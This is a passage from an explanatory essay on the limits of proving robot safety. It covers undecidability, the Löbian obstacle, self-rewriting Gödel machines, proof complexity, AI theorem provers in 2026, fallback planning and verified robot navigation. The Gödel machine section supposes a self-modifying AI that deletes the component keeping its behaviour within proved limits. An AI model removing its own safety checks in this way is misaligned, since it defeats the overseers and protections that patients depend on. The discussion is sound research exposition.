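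Limited memory doesn't prevent this, because the theorem covers only modules small enough for robots to use. The proof assumes only that the module is deterministic and that robots can call it, so the module need not be a computer program. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers can't rely on an "ethical governor" that always gives the right verdict on every robot.

### Undecidability from motion

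Continuous motion can make a question undecidable even when the robot's software is very simple. Engineers often model a moving machine as a hybrid automaton, which has a finite number of modes, such as driving and braking, and variables that change continuously in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a water tank whose level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second with the valve in one position and rises by 1 to 3 centimetres per second with it in the other.

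Verifying that such a model is safe means showing that it cannot reach a bad state, such as an overflowing tank. Henzinger and colleagues found an algorithm that always settles this for models with limits on their rates, like the tank, if two conditions hold. The model must never compare variables with different rates, and it must reset a variable whenever it changes the limits on that variable's rate. If either condition is missing, no such algorithm exists.

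Models whose only continuous variables are clocks are decidable, but adding even one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes them undecidable. In a model of the delivery robot, a stopwatch might measure the total time the medicine drawer has been open.

The proof uses the model to simulate a computer. A machine with two counters, each holding a whole number, can carry out any computation that an ordinary program can. Henzinger and colleagues store each counter's value as a clock reading. In a simplified version, the number u becomes a reading of 1/2ᵘ seconds, so adding 1 to the counter halves the reading. A clock that never exceeds one second can therefore hold any whole number. Storing the number 50 requires a reading of about 0.9 femtoseconds, or roughly a millionth of a billionth of a second, and no hospital robot measures time that precisely.

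Making a model more realistic, for example by adding noise, does not always make it decidable. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (2020) cites an earlier proof that undecidability remains in robust models, which have to treat sufficiently similar runs alike. The paper also proves that, for models with random delays, even approximating the probability of reaching a bad state is undecidable in general.

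Limiting the question to a fixed period doesn't always make it decidable either. According to *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011), it can remain undecidable even for the first unit of time if variables can both rise and fall. The model can change mode any number of times within that unit, whereas a robot's processor can take only a limited number of steps per second. Decidability can also depend on the constants in the model. According to *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999), models with clocks are decidable if the coefficients in their conditions are rational, but undecidable if the coefficients can be 1 and √2.

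Mitra's lecture *Reachability analysis* concludes that automatic verification of safety properties is impossible for this class of models. This is true of the class as a whole, but a particular model can still have a short proof, and researchers have verified many hybrid systems.

They can also address a slightly different question. The method in *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) checks only a limited distance ahead and tolerates a small numerical error, δ (delta), on the safe side. For a wide range of models, the checker then always returns one of two answers described in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012): either the system is safe up to that limit, or it would become unsafe if some of its numbers changed by at most δ.

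In the braking example, the robot detects people at 3 metres and stops with half a metre to spare. A checker with δ set to 1 centimetre should confirm that this is safe. If the sensor's range were 2.505 metres, the robot would stop with only 5 millimetres to spare, and the checker might report a problem although the original model is safe. Few engineers would object to this false alarm, since nobody should rely on a 5-millimetre margin around a patient.

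### Verifiers that may answer "unknown"

The company in the first example promised too much. A verifier that may return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" can be right every time it answers "safe" or "unsafe". Contrary cannot make it wrong, because "unknown" is an acceptable answer whatever the robot does next. The gatekeeper can refuse whenever the verifier returns "unknown".

However, a sound verifier of this kind will always reject some safe programs. Engineers can improve it by adding a new method of proof, but the improved version will still reject some. Its practical value depends on how often it approves the programs that a hospital wants to use.

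Engineers can choose those programs, an advantage the theorems leave out. Rice's theorem concerns a verifier that must judge any program. A robot needs only one good program, and its designers can write the program and its proof together. For example, they can give every loop a fixed maximum number of repetitions, so that it is certain to end. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting which programs a robot may run.

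Designers can also choose which questions to send to the prover. The gatekeeper's question about the gap between the robot and a person involves only adding and comparing real numbers and multiplying them by constants. Such statements are decidable, so the theorems about arbitrary programs don't apply to this question.

Hardware can make some questions unnecessary. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that hold whatever its software does. Suppose the delivery robot's motor cannot turn the wheels faster than 1 metre per second on a level floor. Then "never drives faster than 1 metre per second on a level floor" is a trivial property in Rice's sense, because every program has it, including Contrary. Somebody still has to check that the motor has this limit. This approach works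 for speed and force, but no simple device can prevent the robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

### Finite memory

Every real robot has finite memory, whereas the halting problem is about programs with no memory limit. A machine with finite memory and no outside input either stops or returns to a state it has been in before, after which it repeats the same steps forever. Running it for as many steps as it has states therefore shows whether it stops. If the machine receives input, a program can instead explore every state the machine can reach. Safety questions about a finite model of a robot are therefore decidable in principle.

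This helps very little in practice. One kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so it has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had checked 10²⁰ states per second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10¹¹⁸ states, a negligible fraction of the total.

If the robot that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture has one kilobyte of memory, it can only test numbers up to a certain size, so a finite search would settle whether it ever enters the radiotherapy rooms. But even half a kilobyte can hold numbers with more than 1,200 digits. If the smallest exception has 900 digits, nobody could find it by trying every number in turn.

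But a large number of states doesn't by itself make a proof difficult. If the robot uses its kilobyte only to record the temperature of the medicine, and no decision depends on that record, a proof about its route can ignore all 8,192 bits. A good proof covers enormous numbers of states at once. The impossibility theorem no longer applies here, so the practical question is whether a short enough proof exists and how long it takes to find.

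Finite memory also changes the argument about Contrary. A verifier that explored all of a robot's states would generally need more memory than the robot has, so the robot couldn't run it on its own program. A large computer outside the robot could still run the verifier on that program, as long as the robot couldn't ask it for the answer first.

### Which claims of impossibility survive

No program can give a correct "yes" or "no" for every possible robot program with unlimited memory. Better AI won't change this, because the impossibility proofs apply to any algorithm. A fully general method therefore cannot work by judging whatever robot a customer brings in. It could still be a method of building robots along with proofs about their behaviour, and none of these theorems rules out one that works for every task a hospital has.

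The result about the ethical governor also holds, but a gatekeeper can avoid the situation it describes. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's module has to predict which instruction a robot will send, and the robot can use the prediction to choose a different one. A gatekeeper can wait until the robot has chosen and then inspect the instruction itself. In their example, this means checking whether the instruction is "left" or "right". If the robot waits for the gatekeeper's verdict before it chooses, both wait forever and no instruction goes out.

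Their advice that ethical laws for robots must not allow "meaningful alternative opinions" is less convincing. Their example is a rule that always puts the passengers' survival first in a trolley problem. But a robot could still send an instruction that breaks this rule, so whether an instruction obeys it remains a non-trivial property by their definition. Clear rules are still useful because a gatekeeper can test an instruction against them.

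*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues that machines that infer their moral commitments from experience cannot be full moral agents. According to the paper, a moral agent must be able to decide in every scenario, but the halting problem prevents these machines from always determining whether an action has a moral property while remaining consistent with their commitments.

The halting problem doesn't show that a robot can't check its actions against an ordinary set of commitments. If a robot has three commitments in propositional logic, a program can always determine whether an action is consistent with them. The halting problem does matter if the commitments are about what arbitrary programs will do, but people can't be expected to settle all such questions either. A nurse can't predict whether every computer program will stop, and few would conclude from this that she isn't a moral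 agent. There may be good arguments against moral agency in machines, but they would have to be based on something a nurse has that a machine lacks.

Young's claim is about difficulty, not impossibility. He considers a simplified task in which an AI checks whether its instructions have a consistent reading, and he reports a proof that this task is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are decidable, but no known method solves all of them quickly. Young infers that any practical system that makes such judgements quickly must use heuristics and leave some cases unverified. This inference is too strong for a particular robot, because the result concerns the hardest cases, and programs often completely solve large NP-complete problems that have a helpful structure.

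### Can a robot prove its own prover sound?

A robot that acts on proofs relies on a theory, T, made up of its axioms and rules. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if T is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, the robot cannot prove in T that T never leads to a contradiction.

A new version of Contrary shows why. It searches for a proof in T that it will never enter the radiotherapy rooms, and enters them if it finds one.

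1. Suppose the robot entered. T could then prove that it enters, because following a finite run step by step needs only simple arithmetic.
2. But the robot enters only after finding a proof in T that it never does. T would therefore prove two contradictory statements.
3. So if T is consistent, the robot never enters.
4. T includes enough arithmetic to carry out this reasoning itself. If T could also prove that T is consistent, it would prove that the robot never enters.
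5. The robot would find that proof and enter, which would make T inconsistent.

So if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. Such a proof would give no reassurance anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is a contradiction. A robot therefore cannot establish in advance, as a general principle, that whatever T proves is true.

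This matters when a machine has to approve its own replacement. Suppose the delivery robot's controller accepts new software only if it can prove in T that every command the new software issues is safe. The new software also uses T, and issues a command only after finding a proof that the command is safe. The obvious argument for approving it goes like this:

1. If the new software issues command c, then T proves that c is safe.
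2. If T proves that c is safe, then c is safe.
3. So every command that the new software issues is safe.

The controller can prove line 1 by examining the software. It can use line 2 for every command only if T proves line 2 for every command. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every command is safe, including one to drive into a patient. The controller therefore can't approve the new software in this way, even though the new software is just as careful.

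*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* calls this the Löbian obstacle and says it is unclear whether anyone can overcome it. The survey asks for agents that also avoid the procrastination paradox, in which an agent must press a button at some point but leaves the task to its successor because it can prove that the successor will make sure it gets done. Every successor reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. An agent can therefore go wrong by trusting its successors too readily, as well as by being unable to trust them.

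One partial remedy is to give the controller a stronger theory than its replacement, for example T together with an axiom that everything T proves is true. The controller can then approve software that uses T. But each replacement has a weaker theory than the one before, so if the designers provide for ten replacements, the tenth can't use this argument to approve an eleventh. Another partial remedy is for people to approve the replacements themselves, using a stronger theory. Standard set theory, for example, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but people then have to trust set theory.

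Another remedy is to keep the old checker and have it test each proof that the new software produces, as the gatekeeper does, without first establishing that all of the software's future proofs will be valid. This is enough for a delivery robot, whose manufacturer can leave the checker unchanged when it updates everything else, but not for a machine that would replace the checker too.

### The Gödel machine

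In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a hypothetical program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. Nobody has built a complete version. In *Gödel Machines*, the program's initial code contains axioms that describe its hardware, the code itself, and a utility function, which scores how well the program does. His later overview of AI, *2006* (2007), adds that the axioms include whatever is known about the environment.

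The program works roughly like this:

1. It carries out its ordinary task with its current code.
2. It also searches through pairs consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof.
3. When it finds a valid proof that making the rewrite now will give higher utility than continuing to search, it makes the rewrite.

Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal because the proof has to account for the option of waiting for a better one. "Optimal" is relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms leave out a doorway, the program can prove that a dangerous rewrite is useful. The program also has to ignore any real improvement whose benefit it can't prove.

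Some rewrites fit this scheme well. The program can justify replacing a slow route-finding routine by proving that a faster one always returns the same routes. Improving the proof searcher is harder, because much of the benefit comes from rewrites that the new searcher will make later. To show that those rewrites will be good, the program would have to rely on proofs it hasn't seen, and it would then face the Löbian obstacle.

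The program can also rewrite itself to remove the proof searcher, if it proves that this increases utility. For a robot in a hospital, that could mean deleting the component that keeps its behaviour within proved limits. The proof would protect patients only to the extent that the utility function and the axioms already did.

### Verified proof checkers

A proof checker can be wrong in two ways. Its program may have a bug and accept a proof that breaks the rules, or the rules themselves may allow a proof of a false statement. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what one can prove about the rules, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a checker's program follows them.

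In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify its own core, which is only a few hundred lines long. To get round Gödel's theorem, he proved the soundness of a slightly weaker version of its logic, and then of the full logic using an additional axiom. Later researchers proved, for the provers Milawa and Candle, that the machine code the processor runs produces only statements that are true according to the prover's logic.

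The proof that a checker is correct is long and has to be checked by another prover, so people still have to trust that prover. But an error would have to get past both the verified checker and the prover that verified it. Engineers can reduce the risk further by running the same proof through several independently written checkers.

The gatekeeper's checker could be much simpler than any of these. Its statements about distances and speeds need only the decidable arithmetic of real numbers, which can be proved consistent in ordinary mathematics. For such a robot, a contradiction in the logic is far less likely than a bug in the checker's program, which engineers can look for with the same tools they use on the rest of the software.

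## How long would the proofs take to find?

A proof is useful to a robot only if the prover finds it before the robot has to act. So even designers who avoid unprovable statements need to know how long the search for a proof can take.

### Short theorems with long proofs

Suppose somebody had a formula that gave, for any theorem of n symbols, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. The limit could be 2ⁿ symbols or something far more generous, as long as a program could calculate it. A program could then settle whether any first-order statement is a theorem:

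1. Count the symbols in the statement and calculate the limit.
2. List every string of symbols up to that length.
3. Run a proof checker on each string.
4. Answer "yes" if one of them is a proof of the statement, and "no" otherwise.

Church and Turing proved that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no computable formula gives an upper limit on the length of every theorem's shortest proof. A prover needs at least as much time as it takes to write the proof down. So if it has to handle theorems of arbitrary subtlety, nobody can calculate how long it must run before its failure to find a proof shows that none exists.

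A short statement can need an extremely long proof. In *A Curious Inference* (1987), the logician George Boolos gave five one-line premises. Three define a function f that grows extremely fast. The other two are that the number 1 has a property D, and that whenever a number has D, the next number has it too. It follows that f(5, 5) has D. In first-order logic, the number of symbols needed to prove this is at least the value of a tower of powers (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) with 65,536 twos. In second-order logic, which can also make statements about all properties of numbers, the proof takes about a page.

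Robot designers face a mild version of this. Suppose an axiom guarantees that a robot that is safe before a command is still safe after it. A prover without a rule of induction has to apply the axiom 288,000 times, once per command, to prove that the delivery robot is safe at the end of an eight-hour shift. With induction, the proof takes a few lines. Richer logics shorten many proofs in this way, but they don't provide a time limit for the search, because the argument about listing strings applies to any logic with checkable proofs and no decision procedure.

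Designers can limit the length of proofs, for example by having the gatekeeper reject any proof longer than 10,000 symbols. A machine can always decide whether a statement has a proof that short. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly it could do so. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to the length limit, or to its square, machines could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. His question is essentially what computer scientists now call P versus NP, which asks whether there is always a quick way to find a solution to a problem if solutions are quick to check. It is still open, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out that the algorithms for propositional logic that AI companies announced in late 2026 don't settle it.

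### What the decidable questions cost

The simplest language a robot can use is propositional logic, in which every variable is either true or false. To prove a command safe, the prover shows that no setting of the variables makes the command lead to harm. The delivery robot's model has 25 variables, few enough for a laptop to try every setting. But to show that no ten-step sequence of moves leads into the radiotherapy rooms, the prover needs a separate copy of the variables for each step. That makes 250 variables, with about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ settings.

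Modern solvers avoid trying most combinations of variable settings. When a partial setting leads to a contradiction, the solver works out which variables caused it and records a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. Solvers can handle industrial problems with millions of variables this way, but they fail on some small ones. Suppose 21 robots each need their own charging bay and there are only 20 bays. A person can see by counting that this is impossible. The solver's recorded rules amount to resolution steps, the kind that QA3 used, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of bays, although a solver that can count has a short proof.

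Until October 2026, most computer scientists also believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a list of rules, each involving at most three of them. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs about 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic then published algorithms whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, roughly in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n).

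If the proofs are right, the hypothesis is false, but no robot will run faster as a result. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, assumed that OpenAI's proof is correct and examined when its algorithm would be faster than trying every setting. If the constant is 3, the general version is faster only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. Where each variable occurs in only a few rules, the proof guarantees an improvement only once the number of variables and rules has more than a billion binary digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) uses a simplified model of running time and finds that variants of that algorithm give no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

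In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) suggest returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990, that no algorithm can solve every propositional problem of length L within 2^(L^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. They show that many results about how hard other problems are still hold under this hypothesis, with only a tiny loss. The worst-case time therefore still looks almost exponential.

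Structure in the problem helps far more. Dias and Lima give the example of 100 switches that fall into two groups of 50, with no rule linking the groups. Working through each group separately takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hospital designers could get the same benefit by ensuring that the doors in one wing never affect the robots in another.

Statements about distances and speeds need real numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide any statement built from addition, multiplication and comparison of real numbers. The general method removes "for every" and "there is" from the statement one variable at a time. James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved in 1988 that the computation this takes can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) for n variables. A robot and three people on a flat floor already require 16 variables, two for each position and two for each velocity.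 For n = 16, 2^(2ⁿ) has almost 20,000 digits. The gatekeeper's question about the gap takes much less computation. At a fixed driving speed, the question is only whether one linear inequality follows from a few others, which linear programming settles in polynomial time.

STRIPS-style planning is, as far as anyone knows, harder than 3-SAT in the worst case. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. One difficulty is that the plan can be very long. The Tower of Hanoi takes 7 moves with 3 discs but more than a billion with 30, and a planner that lists every move needs at least enough time to write the list.

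Proving that a plan is the best one takes longer still. On 18 March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. According to Eurasia Review, researchers needed another 14 months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter trip exists. But by June 2003 they had shown that any better route could save at most 69 units out of 855,597. A delivery robot rarely needs a stronger guarantee than that, and can set off with a plan that is provably close to the shortest.

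Moving an arm through a cluttered room is difficult for a similar reason. John Reif showed in 1979 that motion planning for jointed bodies is at least as hard as any PSPACE problem. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 10¹⁴ combinations, and a computer testing a million per second would need about three years to try them all. Practical planners instead test random positions and connect the collision-free ones. They will almost certainly find a path eventually if one exists with some room to spare, but if there is no path they keep sampling, so they can't prove that the arm is unable to reach the cup.

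### What AI provers could do by late 2026

Despite these worst cases, a prover can be very good at theorems with reasonably short proofs, and AI has improved quickly at proving them. In 2024, Omohundro wrote that several experts expected systems based on language models to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. He believed this would make many safety applications possible.

In July 2024, two DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean. DeepMind said the systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

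A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model worked within the contestants' time limits. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), it solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and former medallists graded them for OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though their criteria were slightly stricter.

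The setters of contest problems already know the solutions, and graders can mark answers in an afternoon. Answers to research problems are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish for such problems without expert review.

A Lean proof can replace part of that review. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model produced the mathematical arguments, and staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no "sorry", which marks an unproved step. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra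 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten solutions would take roughly $2,000 of computing. The programmer Willison (2026) took this to be the cost of each problem. He also noticed that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, that effort used a large swarm of AI agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Nearly all of these came from a single agent answering a single prompt. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according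 to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Nobody had independently verified the claims when they appeared, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that Lean hasn't checked, according to Infobae's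 *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Where a Lean proof exists, people still have to check what it proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says that its model found a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and that Lean checked it the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* describes a smaller mismatch in this case, where the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis.

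Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that two outside researchers found a second major result in the argument of a 24 November preprint on matrix multiplication, which OpenAI had not announced and Lean had not fully checked. The second result was still unconfirmed in early December.

The experts' forecast about ability looks right, and perhaps too cautious, since the solutions announced in August were to problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for at least ten years. Applications have come more slowly, and ARIA was still building its toolkit in late 2026.

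### Proving programs correct

A robot's designers need proofs about programs more often than proofs about fluid flow. Proofs about programs usually contain few deep ideas but many cases. In the programming language Dafny, and in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, an automatic solver does most of the reasoning. The programmer adds hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. In Lean, the person or AI has to supply more of the proof.

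*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc, Max Tegmark and colleagues, compares the three. A language model receives a formal specification and has to write a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate of off-the-shelf models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

On the easier task of adding hints to finished Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. On *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model at the time wrote correct code for 61% of the tasks but found a proof for only 3.6% of them at the first attempt.

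All these scores are more than a year old, and the models behind the mathematical results of 2026 would probably do much better. Most of the tasks are short exercises, such as sorting a list. A robot's controller is far longer, and its designers don't start with a finished specification.

### Questions the prover didn't choose

OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups of results solves one problem, the release covers about 9% of them. Infobae reports that Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model didn't solve. That would also help robot designers, who need to know which kinds of question make a prover fail.

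A perfect score on 4,000 problems wouldn't show that a prover is complete, because a complete prover must be able to prove every theorem, not only those tested. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length and checks each one is complete and easy to write, but it is far too slow to be useful. An AI prover is much faster because it searches where its training suggests a proof is likely, but it may never try the proof that a particular theorem needs. Designers can run both side by side, so that the AI supplies nearly all the answers in practice and the slow prover makes the pair complete.

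Unlike a mathematician, the delivery robot also can't put aside a hard problem for an easier one, because the questions it has to answer depend on who walks into the corridor.

A better prover doesn't supply axioms about the world either. The Navier–Stokes proof is about an ideal fluid that obeys certain equations, and no extension of it would reveal a kink in the tube of a patient's drip, because somebody has to look at the tube to find that out. A stronger prover may do more damage with a false axiom, because it finds more of the axiom's consequences. If the hospital's map still shows a corridor that builders have closed, a stronger planner will find more unusable routes through it.

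### Hours of search and milliseconds of control

The delivery robot receives 10 commands a second, and many robot arms need 1,000. The next table compares some proof searches with the slower rate.

| Search | Time for one result | Commands due in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Necula and Lee's prover, for a packet filter | 5 to 10 seconds | 50 to 100 |
| OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts, on average | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | About 108,000 |
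| Bremner and colleagues' model checker, for a choice between three tasks | 64 to 76 hours | 2.3 to 2.7 million |

If the robot drove on for three hours while it waited for permission, its sensor would have to detect an approaching person 27 kilometres away.

The comparison is harsh, because these searches were for difficult or general results and a robot's daily questions are mostly simple. Automatic solvers often answer simple questions about arithmetic within milliseconds. But a small change in the wording of a question can increase that time to minutes, and a good average isn't enough for a controller that has to meet its deadline in every cycle. Faster hardware helps little if the search time doubles with each extra variable, because a computer a thousand times faster can then handle only about ten more variables in the same time.

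### When no proof arrives

If no proof arrives while a robot arm is standing still in an empty cell, the arm can stay where it is. The factory loses some production, but nobody gets hurt.

Other robots have no such option. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a collision. A robot lifting a patient out of bed can't just switch off its motors, and if it locks its joints instead, the patient is left hanging in the air until somebody comes. In these situations, doing nothing has consequences of its own, so it needs a proof as much as any other action.

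A poor choice of default can be worse than stopping. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had thrown her into its path. The taxi stopped and then tried to pull over, which is sensible after many collisions, but the woman was under the car and it dragged her about 6 metres. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

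Designers can do much of the searching before the robot starts work. For the contact requirement, they can prove one theorem that covers every speed up to 1 metre per second. Suppose the robot drives at v metres per second for another 0.1 seconds and then has to stop for somebody walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. With the same brakes and reaction time as before, the gap shrinks by at most

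v²/2 + 1.8v + 0.45 metres.

The gatekeeper now only has to put the speed into the formula and compare the result with the sensor's reading, which takes a tiny fraction of a millisecond. At 1 metre per second the formula gives 2.75 metres, the same threshold as in the earlier example. If the nearest person is 2 metres away, a robot starting from rest may drive at about 0.7 metres per second, so it can now make some progress in a busy corridor.

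Few requirements reduce to such a simple formula. Engineers can also divide the robot's possible situations into cells, prove a safe action for each cell and store the answers in a table. This works well for three or four variables. A robot and three people involve 16 variables, and if each variable were divided into 100 intervals, the table would need 10³² entries.

For the remaining questions, the robot can search while it moves, provided that it always has a proved way out:

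1. Before it starts, the robot has a fallback, which is a sequence of actions that provably brings it to a state where it can safely remain.
2. While it carries out one command, the prover looks for a next command together with a new fallback that starts where that command ends.
3. If the proof arrives in time, the robot carries out the new command and keeps the new fallback.
4. If it doesn't, the robot carries out the old fallback.

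The robot never enters a situation without a proved way out, however slow the prover is. A late proof delays the medicine but doesn't endanger anybody, as long as the assumptions φ hold.

The patient-lifting robot's first fallback is to lower the patient back onto the bed. Before a nurse rolls the bed away, the robot needs a new fallback, such as lowering the patient into a wheelchair that is already in place with its brakes on. The bed has to stay until the prover has finished. The nurse therefore has to know that the robot is relying on the bed, and φ has to include the assumption that she won't move it too early.

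The need for a fallback also limits where a robot can go. A car that relies on stopping on the hard shoulder has to find another fallback before it enters a tunnel that has no hard shoulder. If the delivery robot has no proved fallback for a new hospital wing, it has to wait at the entrance until somebody describes the wing to it or carries the medicine in.

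## What has been proved about robots that move?

A fallback such as braking needs a proof that the robot will stop in time. The proof has to cover every instant of the movement, including the instants between the software's decisions. A delivery robot that checks its surroundings ten times a second could clip a door frame between two checks, even if it was clear of the frame at both checks.

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete decisions by software. No algorithm settles every safety question about them, but people working with provers have found proofs that settle many particular questions.

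### Programs that include motion

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic for these proofs. It describes a robot and its surroundings as a hybrid program, which can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use the example of a robot that has to drive along a corridor without hitting anything. Here d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, V is the robot's top speed and ε (epsilon) is the longest time between two runs of its controller. In outline, the program is:

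1. Set the speed v to 0 or, if d ≥ εV, to any value from 0 to V.
2. Let d shrink at the rate v for any length of time up to ε.
3. Stop here or go back to line 1.

Line 2 is the differential equation d′ = −v, where d′ is the rate of change of d. The program leaves some choices open, such as which speed the robot picks. A proof has to cover every choice, so it holds for any controller that stays within the program's limits. Engineers can later install a smoother controller within those limits without proving the theorem again.

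For a program α, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every run of α, and ⟨α⟩ψ means that ψ is true after at least one run. A safety theorem has the form φ → [α]ψ, which is the earlier φ ⇒ ψ with the robot's program written into the formula. For the corridor robot, ψ is d ≥ 0, and φ is the assumption that d, V and ε are not negative at the start.

Because the program can repeat any number of times, a prover can't check its runs one by one. It instead uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true in every round and implies ψ. Here the invariant can be d ≥ 0 itself. If the robot sets its speed to 0, d doesn't change. The robot drives only if d is at least εV, and it covers at most εV before its controller runs again, so d stays at or above 0. A robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a controller that runs ten times per second may drive on only if the nearest obstacle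 is at least 5 centimetres away.

In this model the robot stops instantly, which no real robot can do. Bohrer and colleagues consider the model accurate enough because their robot drives slowly relative to its braking power. For example, a robot that brakes from 0.2 metres per second at 2 metres per second squared travels 1 centimetre before it stops, so its designers should add that centimetre to the required distance.

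The KeYmaera provers implement Platzer's logic. They split a hybrid program into parts until only decidable statements about real numbers remain. The newest, KeYmaera X, has a core of about 1,700 lines of code, compared with about 66,000 in the original KeYmaera. *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS* (2024) describes an implementation of the same logic in PVS, an older proof assistant.

### A robot among moving people

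Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used KeYmaera to verify the dynamic window algorithm, a common method of avoiding collisions. Their robot drives forwards along arcs. In each cycle, its controller can brake, stay at rest or, if the clearance is large enough, accelerate along a new arc. Obstacles can move in any direction at speeds up to V and turn at any moment.

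The team proved four kinds of safety:

| Property | What the robot guarantees | What φ assumes about others |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | It never touches an obstacle | Nothing else moves |
| Passive safety | It is at rest whenever it touches an obstacle | Nobody moves faster than V |
| Passive friendly safety | It also leaves others enough room to stop | They react and brake at least as well as stated |
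| Passive orientation safety | It is passively safe towards everything in its field of view | Anyone outside its view keeps clear of it |

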